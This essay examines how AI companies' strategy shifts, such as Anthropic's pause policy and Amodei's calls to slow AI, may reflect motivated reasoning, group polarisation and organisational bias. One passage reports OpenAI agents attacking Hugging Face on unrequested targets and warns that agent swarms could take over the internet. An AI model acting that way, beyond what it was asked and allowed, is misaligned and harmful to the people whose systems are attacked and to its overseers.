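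In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

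In the two and a half years since 2023, Anthropic had learned how hard testing is and how slowly governments act. But the argument about careless rivals was well known before the policy existed. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an earlier version by the blogger Scott Alexander, who warned that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first. A promise to pause unilaterally only matters when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage and rivals haven't stopped. If those conditions are a good reason to drop the promise, Anthropic already had good reason not to make it.

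### Amodei's change of mind about speed

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* was published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In it, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down. He allowed for a slight slowdown if chip export restrictions gave democracies a large enough lead. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello.

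By September Amodei was writing that "we must slow the pace". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, working together on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies and governments coordinate, and that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer.

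He still thinks that the pause an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense then. Models couldn't yet act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about alignment research, but people could also have used time in 2023 to build the means of slowing down later, such as the "off switch" MIRI proposed that year. Laws and treaties take longer to prepare than experiments.

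Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to the proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the AI race, and some critics took their support as a bad sign. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier that protects the leading companies from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

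In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous models from release or even from training. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to make later models more capable.

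Anthropic also acted alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

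Anthropic's six-week delay weakens the charge that pacing is only a way to protect a company from competitors, because a delay that binds nobody else gives rivals a chance to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he made no lasting promise to delay again. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause alone nine months earlier, and it chose the timing and length of this delay itself.

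### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how far each measure would push back particular milestones:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
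| 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the group thinks its model slightly understates the first one. It may seem odd that a six-week delay would buy only a few days, but research continues while the training run waits. Suppose that the new model will make research faster by a fraction *g*. If it arrives *D* days late, the company falls behind by *gD* days of work at the old speed, and then catches up at the new speed, so the net delay is

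*gD* / (1 + *g*)

If the new model makes research 7% faster, getting it 42 days late sets the company back by about 2.7 days. If it makes research 50% faster, the setback is 14 days. A single 14-day wait costs less than a day in the first case and nearly five days in the second, but a standing rule imposes that cost with every new model, and the cost grows as the models become better at research. (This is much simpler than the group's own model, which also has to estimate how capable each generation will be.)

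The estimate of two to three days shows that delaying one training run is a poor way to slow AI down. The delay may still have been useful, because Anthropic wanted six more weeks to work on the security and alignment of one model, and it gets those weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety work needs. If a year or two were enough, the United States might be able to slow down alone and still stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

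Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's founding strategy. By leading, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. That trade-off might be worthwhile if the practices were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He also notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks such an example is less powerful than one set by the leader.

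### A check on the forecasts

All these plans depended on guesses about how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such guesses in a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on various risks. Four of the questions about AI had answers by 2025. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

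AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, so this was bias rather than noise, and averaging more forecasts of the same kind wouldn't have fixed it. Most superforecasters had no stake in an AI company, so people can share a bias without a financial incentive.

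The test had only four related questions, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and opinions about long-term danger. People who expected faster progress predicted its speed more accurately, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction.

MIRI's forecasts are harder to score. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review how well the book has aged and list many alarming events since it came out, but they are assessing their own work. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet will be easier to check, because he gave a date range. If he is right, AI will become capable of this between March and September 2027.

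### What a change of plan tells us

The three organisations made seven main changes:

| Change | What was new | What people could have argued earlier |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, about 2003: from speeding up AI to making it safe | Very little | Intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims |
| MIRI, about 2014–15: from a world-altering AI to a limited one | Little | A limited system should be easier to make safe |
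| MIRI, 2023: from technical research to seeking a halt | Failed research, better models, a receptive public | A small team can't safely do this alone |
| OpenAI, 2019: from donations to investors with capped returns | The cost of computing | Investors' interests may conflict with the mission |
| OpenAI, 2025: from capped returns to ordinary shares | Still larger costs | The same |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no more commitment to pause alone | Unclear tests, slow governments | Rivals may not stop |
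| Anthropic, September 2026: from calling a slowdown untenable to asking for one | Faster progress, the attack on Hugging Face | Safety work needs time to keep up |

Five of the seven changes reversed something the organisation had defended. The other two, MIRI's narrower target and OpenAI's second restructuring, took existing plans further. This pattern fits Bostrom's view that crucial considerations turn up most often when people pursue very large goals, but the seven aren't a fair sample of AI strategies, because organisations with eventful histories attract more attention.

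We should therefore expect honest planners to reverse their strategies fairly often, and self-serving ones to do so whenever their interests change. Suppose an honest organisation has an 80% chance of reversing within a decade and a self-serving one 70%. If you start out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, seeing a reversal raises the probability that the organisation is honest from 50% to only 53%.

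The direction of the changes is more informative. Someone who weighs evidence well can't predict which way new evidence will change their mind, because if they could, they would have changed it already. If a company's changes of plan keep favouring its revenue, either its earlier judgements or its later ones are probably biased. Of the four changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, three loosened a limit on commercial growth and one went the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a 31% chance of at least three favouring growth, so the pattern is only weak evidence of bias.

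Organisations also differ in how they treat their own tests. MIRI admitted that its main research had failed, moved most of its effort elsewhere, and told donors that it didn't know how many of them would fund the new work. Anthropic wrote down in 2023 what would make it pause, but removed the commitment before it ever had to. MIRI had far less money at stake, which made it easier to be honest. Amodei says that Anthropic will delay its next model for longer than six weeks if it needs to, but he hasn't said what result would make it do so.

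## How does one person's bias become a group's belief?

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes of plan loosened a limit on their growth, but that could have happened without anyone lying. People who sincerely try to be fair can still reach the conclusion that suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda, who set out the standard account in 1990, argued that wanting a conclusion to be true makes a person more likely to reach it.

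### How a wish becomes a belief

Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025) that someone can have both at once, and that researchers usually speak of motivated reasoning when the directional goal is stronger. The directional goal may be about money, or just about pleasure, as when a coffee drinker reads that coffee is bad for them. Hutmacher and colleagues think that how much a belief matters to people's identity best predicts how strongly they will reason this way, though they aren't sure that identity is always involved.

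Take an engineer who hopes that a model is ready for release:

1. The engineer wants the conclusion "it is safe enough".
2. They look for reasons to believe it, and find some.
3. They accept welcome test results quickly and go over unwelcome ones looking for mistakes.
4. They end up with a list of real reasons, mostly on one side, and sincerely believe what the list supports.

Experiments support the middle steps. A 2009 review of many studies by William Hart and colleagues found that when people choose what to read, the odds are almost two to one that they pick something they agree with. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked students to judge political arguments objectively. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to think of objections.

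Suppose there are twenty equally good studies of a question, ten on each side, and a determined critic could find a serious flaw in six out of every ten. Someone who checks them all will keep four on each side. Someone who prefers one side reads all ten studies that support it but only five that oppose it, and looks for flaws only in those five. They will keep ten studies on their side and two on the other. Every flaw they found is real, so checking their objections won't reveal the bias.

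It is hard to prove that a wish caused a particular belief, because two people who start with different opinions may treat the same evidence differently without any wishful thinking. Someone with good reasons for a view should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as you should doubt a kitchen thermometer that reads 60 degrees on a cool day. To tell whether a difference comes from wishes or from prior opinions, an experimenter has to assign motives at random.

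### Two sides of one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran an experiment based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real case in Texas, and the experimenters randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a small reward for a close guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

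In these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice the defendants'. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with 98 business students. Among pairs who received no special instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. The size of this gap also predicted whether a pair would settle. Across the whole experiment, it averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

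An earlier version of the experiment, published in 1995, tested when the bias arises (described in Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Half the students learned their role before they read the testimony. The other half read it, made their guesses, and only then learned their role, just before negotiating. The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. About 72% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start reached a settlement, compared with 94% of the pairs who learned them later.

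That result is less secure than it looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller. One of their statistical analyses favoured no effect, although they still called the replication a success. There is stronger evidence that people lean towards the side they are given. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe other experiments in which people with assigned roles gave their own verdicts on the same evidence, and those verdicts also leaned towards their side.

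Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and that more background information made this bias worse. Telling people about the bias didn't help either. They expected their opponent to have it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. But when Babcock and colleagues asked students to write down the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

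Students in mock lawsuits are in a very different position from professionals with careers at stake. Real lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers choose which side to work for, so they may have held their opinion before choosing. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also report a bias in what teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania thought was fair. They disagreed about which other school districts were a fair comparison for setting pay, though Autor points out that some of this disagreement may have been a bargaining tactic.

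People who work on AI also choose their side, so an outsider can't tell how much of an employee's optimism or a campaigner's alarm came before the job. The lawsuit experiments show that being assigned a role can be enough to bias people in about half an hour, even when they are paid to be accurate.

### What discussion adds

If people's biases differed, talking might cancel some of them out. But people mostly discuss their work with colleagues, who tend to have the same stake in it.

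In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, left-leaning Boulder and right-leaning Colorado Springs. The participants formed ten groups, usually of six, with everyone in a group from the same city. The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and an international treaty on global warming, and everyone recorded their views anonymously before and after. In almost every group, members ended up with more extreme views than they had started with, an effect called group polarisation. The Boulder groups moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right, and members of the same group agreed with one another more than before.

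One person's bias can become a group's belief even if everyone reasons well. Suppose six people each know two arguments for a policy and one against, no two people know the same argument, and every argument counts for one point. Each person starts out one point in favour. After they share everything they know, each has heard 12 arguments for the policy and six against, and is six points in favour.

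Those arguments came from people who already leaned towards the policy, so they weren't a fair sample of all the arguments, and the extra confidence wasn't justified. Six people from the other city might have brought six arguments for the policy and 12 against, and the full set of 36 would have been evenly balanced. The discussion reduced the noise in each person's small sample of arguments but not the bias they shared, just as averaging the readings of bathroom scales that all read two kilos low gives an average that is still two kilos low.

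People also want their group to think well of them, and they may count the same opinion twice. If Ana persuades Ben that advanced AI is five years away, and Chloe then hears it from both of them, she may think they each reached that view independently. In a field where a few well-known forecasters influence nearly everyone, a hundred people who agree may have only three or four separate reasons between them.

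The Colorado experiment shows that discussion can strengthen opposite conclusions in different groups, so a team's growing confidence after a long meeting is poor evidence that the team is right. The experiment was small and its questions were largely about values, so it doesn't show that groups usually move away from the truth.

### Groupthink

The best-known account of bad group decisions is groupthink, a theory the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972. He studied American foreign policy decisions, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. In the decisions that ended in disaster, he found eight symptoms of groupthink, including an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on people who disagreed, members who kept their doubts to themselves, and self-appointed "mindguards" who protected the group from unwelcome information.

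The evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis compared the disasters with a few successes, such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how each case had ended when he looked for symptoms. That made symptoms easier to find, because after a disaster somebody can nearly always remember a doubt they didn't raise. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that Janis hadn't had, and concluded that the presidents' political calculations explained the decisions better than the dynamics of their advisory groups did.

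Laboratory tests of groupthink have had mixed results. Janis thought that groupthink was most likely in close-knit groups, but when Matie Flowers tested this in 1977, the closeness of the teams made no clear difference. Teams whose leader encouraged discussion did propose more solutions and use more of the available facts. Teams sometimes suppress doubts, but nobody has shown that Janis's eight symptoms form a single condition with a single cause.

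### How one person's denial makes another's more attractive

Janis described what groupthink looks like. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) asks why sensible people would ignore bad news they have all seen, and when the habit would spread. The people in his model enjoy looking forward to a good result and dread a bad one, but they don't copy each other or have private information.

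Imagine a team of five working on a product. Early news about the product is either good or bad, and each member then decides whether to keep working on it. The numbers here are made up to fit the model:

- θ is what the project is worth if everyone works on it. After good news it is +10 (written θ_H), and after bad news it is −10 (θ_L), because continuing does harm.
- *q* is the probability of good news, 0.8.
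- α is the share of a member's result that depends on their own work, 0.2. The other 0.8 depends on their colleagues.
- *c* is the cost of working, 1.
- *s* is the strength of hope and dread. At 0.25, a member who expects a result of 10 gets 2.5 points of pleasure while waiting for it.

Each member's final result is

θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × colleagues' average work]

where work is 1 for someone who continues and 0 for someone who stops. (The full model also has a discount for future results and a cost of suppressing bad news. This example leaves both out.)

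Now the news is bad. A member can accept it and stop, or explain it away and continue.

Suppose the four colleagues accept the news. If the fifth member does too, nothing more happens and they get 0. If the fifth member denies it, they lose 1 from the effort of working and 2 from the harm the work does them (0.2 × 10). But they gain 2.5 from hope, because they expect a result of 10 while they wait. Their total is −0.5, so accepting the news is better.

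Suppose instead that the four colleagues deny the news and continue. The fifth member will lose 8 points from their work whatever that member does. If the fifth member accepts the news, they also lose 2 points from dreading the loss, for a total of −10. If they deny it, they lose 1 point from the effort of working and eventually suffer the full loss of 10. Meanwhile they feel hopeful, though less than before. A person who habitually explains bad news away can't fully trust their own optimism, so they use the original 80% chance that things are fine. They expect (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −10) = 6, which is worth 1.5 in hope. Their total is −9.5, so denial is now slightly better than acceptance.

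| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Member accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| Member denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

In both columns, denial loses the member 3 points, 1 for the work and 2 for the harm, but the comfort it brings differs. Among people who face the facts, that comfort is worth 2.5 points of hope. Among people in denial, it is worth 1.5 points of hope plus relief from 2 points of dread, or 3.5 altogether. The colleagues' denial has made the truth more painful to face, an effect Bénabou calls "mutually assured delusion".

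With these numbers, both patterns are stable for any *s* between about 0.21 and 0.30, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Two teams with the same facts and temperaments could therefore settle into opposite beliefs. A person working alone, with α equal to 1, would have no reason to deny the news, because doing so would lose them 8.5 points.

The result reverses if the project is still worth something after bad news (θ_L is positive). Colleagues who carry on regardless then improve a member's prospects, which makes the truth easier to face, so denial by some members discourages it in others. Bénabou calls this useful optimism "group morale" and gives team sports as an example. He suggests that the same optimistic temperament can help a company at the start and endanger it once its projects could do serious damage.

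Denial harms the group even when the news is good, because people who would have ignored a warning can't be sure that there wasn't one. Averaged over good and bad news, each member of the team in denial is 2.7 points worse off than a member of a team that faces facts. They would all do better to agree in advance to protect anyone who brings bad news. But once they have put work and hope into the project, they may refuse to listen to that person or even punish them. (Managers have more influence on workers' beliefs in the model than workers have on managers', which matters more as organisations grow.)

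Experiments support the part of the model about individuals. When people get information about how their IQ ranks against others', they respond too little to bad news and more fully to good news, and some pay to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared in an experiment with randomly assigned ranks, which revealed nothing about the person.

There is less evidence about groups. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. His best evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the end. People knowingly deceiving others would have protected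 their own money, so these people probably believed what they said. But loyalty or inertia could also explain why employees kept their shares.

### Why AI leaves so much room for bias

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they concluded that it is reliable when a field has stable patterns and experts get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts don't. AI engineers get that kind of feedback on their hunches about training methods but not on whether the AI transition will end well, and people can easily mistake an engineer's skill at choosing training methods for skill at predicting how the transition will go.

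Hard questions also require more judgement calls. Someone estimating the risk from AI has to choose how to frame the question, what to read, which experts to trust and how much weight to give each argument. If bias shifts the odds by only 20% in the same direction at each of these four stages, the odds shift by a factor of 1.2⁴ in total, or about 2.1, which turns a 50% chance into 67%.

The first of those choices can matter more than all the rest. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by listing six things that would all have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. He got about 5%, though he later raised the figure. Nate Soares of MIRI argued the same year that a good outcome needs many things to go right, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. If a list has six independent items, each with a 60% chance, the chance of all six is about 5%.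 The risk of disaster is then 5% if the items are steps towards disaster, but 95% if they are requirements for survival. Both men thought carefully about their lists, and neither framing has to come from wishful thinking. But a reader who hopes for a particular answer can get close to it by choosing which list to start from.

AI companies fit Bénabou's description of the enterprises most at risk of collective denial. They work on a new and complex technology that is likely to be very profitable but has a small chance of causing disaster, and employees who own shares depend heavily on what their colleagues do. An employee who recognises that the company is making a dangerous mistake can rarely stop it alone, and would have to live with a worry that colleagues in denial don't feel.

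The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI. Good evidence that AI is much safer than they feared would be very good news for the world, but they could lose their funding, their standing and the belief that their work is urgent. They may therefore check reassuring studies harder than alarming ones. They also talk mostly to each other, as the groups in Colorado did. And if their movement is wrong, every colleague who keeps issuing warnings further damages its reputation, which makes the mistake more painful for each of them to admit.

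Most people find it unpleasant to believe that AI may kill everyone, so hope pushes safety advocates towards optimism, while their identity and income push them towards pessimism. In a company that builds AI, hope and money usually both push staff towards optimism. The company's staff also tend to have far more money at stake, though this may matter less than it seems. In the lawsuit experiments, $10,000 of the settlement was worth only $1 in real money, and in some versions the students played for points towards a course grade. These small stakes were enough to create a clear bias, so a modest salary at a non-profit doesn't protect against one.

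### A belief's cause is not a refutation

Showing that a belief about AI came from bias doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. An employee may think a model is safe because they own shares in the company, and the model may still be safe. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, whether the belief is a developer's or a critic's. If pointing to people's motives could refute both sides, AI would have to be neither safe nor dangerous.

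Bias changes how strongly a person's opinion counts as evidence. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and you ask an expert who calls safe models safe 90% of the time and unsafe ones safe 20% of the time. If the expert says the model is safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 82%. A second expert, who strongly wants good news, calls safe models safe 95% of the time and unsafe ones safe 80% of the time. The same answer from this expert would raise the probability from 50% to only 54%. It is still weak evidence of safety, and not evidence of danger, because even this expert is more likely to call a model safe when it is safe.

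But if the second expert says the model is unsafe, the probability that it is safe falls to 20%. A biased person's opinion is much stronger evidence when it goes against their interests. This also applies when a safety advocate says a particular danger was exaggerated.

How much this bias matters depends on what other evidence is available. If a company publishes a test that anyone can repeat, outsiders can check the result and ignore the motives of the people who ran it. But sometimes the only evidence is the company's own judgement that its precautions are good enough. Learning that this judgement is biased then removes much of the reason to believe it, without showing whether the precautions are adequate.

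## Does bias grow with the size of an organisation?

Large organisations have one clear advantage in judgement because they employ more people. Individual mistakes partly cancel out when many people weigh in, and a company of 5,000 is more likely than a team of five to include somebody who notices bad news. The advantage shrinks as more of those people make the same mistakes.

Suppose everyone in an organisation estimates the same risk, and each estimate is typically off by σ. Part of the error is common to everybody, because they read the same reports or hope for the same answer, and the rest is personal. Let ρ stand for the common share, which is also the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging *n* estimates leaves

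variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

and the typical error is the square root of that. With σ at 10 percentage points, the typical error of the average is:

| People | No shared error (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

If people's errors are uncorrelated, growing an organisation from 10 people to 5,000 makes their average estimate more than twenty times as accurate. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, the same growth reduces the average's typical error only from 6.1 points to 5.5.

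*Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the same limit as an equivalent number of independent people, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members' biases. Twelve evaluators with a ρ of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise still falls by about 70%, so the panel looks much more dependable than one person but is almost as biased. With a ρ of 0.3, a staff of 5,000 removes bias about as well as 3.3 independent people.

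Experiments with crowds show a similar levelling off. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* combined people's answers to 40 questions and found that bigger crowds were more accurate, but adding people beyond about 20 made very little difference.

Size by itself removes noise but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Bias grows with size only if something about growth makes people's errors more alike or pushes them further in one direction. A ten-person team with ρ at 0.1 has a typical error of 4.4 points. If it becomes a company of 5,000 and ρ rises to 0.3, the typical error increases to 5.5 points.

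Working together could increase bias, but the research is divided. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites some studies in which people's estimates improved when they shared them, and others in which sharing caused herding. Incentives may matter, since *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links selfish rewards to more copying and worse group decisions.

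Companies also don't average their employees' opinions. If five executives decide whether to release a model, their errors are those of five people, however many thousands of others work there. What the other employees add depends on who they are, whether they speak up and how much of what they know reaches the executives.

### Who joins and who leaves

Vojta Kovařík's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts by arguing that, in purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. He imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no other effects, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. A company that followed only its financial interests would risk destroying the world, even if nearly every employee preferred to lose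 the market share.

He then asks how such a company could get its staff to go along. He thinks this could happen without a villain in charge, because companies compete, and those that happen to adopt profitable habits tend to survive. He presents his mechanisms as an "existence proof" and has no data on how strong they are.

Selective hiring is one source of bias. Suppose the true risk is 10% and people's estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so the average estimate is right. If only people who put the risk at 5% or less are willing to join, the staff's average estimate is 2.5%. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, and a survey of the staff would show broad agreement that the risk is low.

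People who leave can shift the average too. If half of a company's staff are worried, and 30% of them leave each year compared with 10% of the others, the worried will make up only about a third of the original staff who remain after three years. In a 2025 comment on Kovařík's essay, an OpenAI employee called selective hiring "very real" and wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress.

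All of this can happen in a small company. The staff average in the hiring example is 2.5% whether the company employs ten people or 5,000. Growth can even weaken the effect. If 20,000 people have the right skills, a company can fill 5,000 jobs with people who put the risk at 5% or less. To fill 10,000 jobs, it has to accept people with estimates of up to 10%, which raises the staff average to 5%.

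A company can also try to hire for caution. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, and that the questions include ones about putting the mission ahead of the share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The sources are anonymous, and some applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue.

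The interview probably keeps out some people who would openly put money first, but candidates can learn the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Suppose 30% of applicants would truly accept the loss, and half of the rest can convince an interviewer that they would too. Then 46% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching enables 90% of the rest to convince the interviewer, the sincere share falls to 32%.

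Even a perfect test of sincerity would not remove another selection effect. Someone who would happily see Anthropic's stock go to zero, but thinks the company makes the world more dangerous, is unlikely to apply. The people who pass may care a great deal about safety and still share the belief that the company's strategy is sound, which is what an outsider would most want them to check.

### Why doubts stay private

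Kovařík's next mechanism would work even if the company hired a fair sample of people. Suppose anyone who objects to a plan loses their job or moves to a less important one, and the company finds somebody else to do the work. The plan goes ahead, and the person who objected has harmed their career without stopping it. Objecting makes sense only if enough others do it at the same time, which is hard to arrange when each employee has a reason to keep quiet.

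Size makes bias worse, at least in a simple model where a company drops a dangerous plan if at least 30% of its staff object openly, and each employee has a 20% chance of objecting. In a company of ten, an employee's objection is decisive if exactly two of the other nine object, which happens about 30% of the time. In a company of 1,000, exactly 299 of the other 999 would have to object, and the chance of that is far below one in a billion. An employee who expects to lose a promotion by objecting therefore has a practical reason to speak up in the small company and almost none in the large one.

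In the model, only the number of objectors counts. In practice, one engineer with a convincing test result can change a decision, and some people will object on principle even if it makes no difference. Staff can also coordinate, as more than a thousand did when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A big workforce makes it easier to collect a thousand names, and a company can't easily replace a thousand people.

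There is also some doubt about how often companies punish dissent directly. The OpenAI employee knew of only one person who had arguably lost their job for acting on fears about extinction, and called the circumstances complicated. More often, the employee wrote, people felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to leave. That comment, from October 2025, describes what one person had seen. It fits Kovařík's argument fairly well, because he says a company can underfund people's work until they leave instead of firing them.

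### What reaches the people who decide

Sometimes nobody objects because no one person knows enough to see the problem. Kovařík imagines a danger that a person can recognise only by knowing three facts, each known to a different team. If the teams rarely talk, every employee can be honest and alert and still miss it.

A larger staff is more likely to include someone who knows several relevant facts at once. If each employee has a 10% chance of knowing each of three facts, and the chances are independent, about one person in 1,000 will know all three. A company of 5,000 will have about five such people, while an organisation of 40 has about a 4% chance of having one. But large companies divide up their work, so the chances are not independent, and a specialist who knows one of the facts may be less likely than average to know the others.

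The number of pairs of people who could talk to each other also grows much faster than the staff. Forty people form 780 pairs, and 5,300 people form about 14 million. The OpenAI employee doubted that deliberate compartmentalisation explained much about the company, but thought that teams in any big company stop talking to each other by default. Getting them to talk takes more effort as the company grows. Even when they do talk, they may not change their plans unless senior managers press them to.

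Somebody who does spot a danger usually has to report it through managers. If each layer passes on a concern with a probability of 0.8, the chance that it survives five layers is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The number of layers of management grows slowly with headcount. If every manager has eight direct reports, each new layer lets the company grow about eightfold, so going from 40 people to 5,000 adds two or three layers. With two layers, 64% of concerns would get through.

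Managers can also understate concerns as they pass them up. If an engineer puts a risk at 20%, and each of five managers in turn lowers the figure by a fifth to avoid sounding alarmist, the chief executive hears about 6.6%.

Losing messages biases what executives hear when managers are more willing to pass on good news than bad. If both were equally likely to get lost, executives would know less but wouldn't hear a slanted account. If each layer passes on good news with a probability of 0.95, 77% of it gets through five layers. A chief executive whose staff send up equal amounts of good and bad news will hear about 2.4 reassuring messages for every worrying one.

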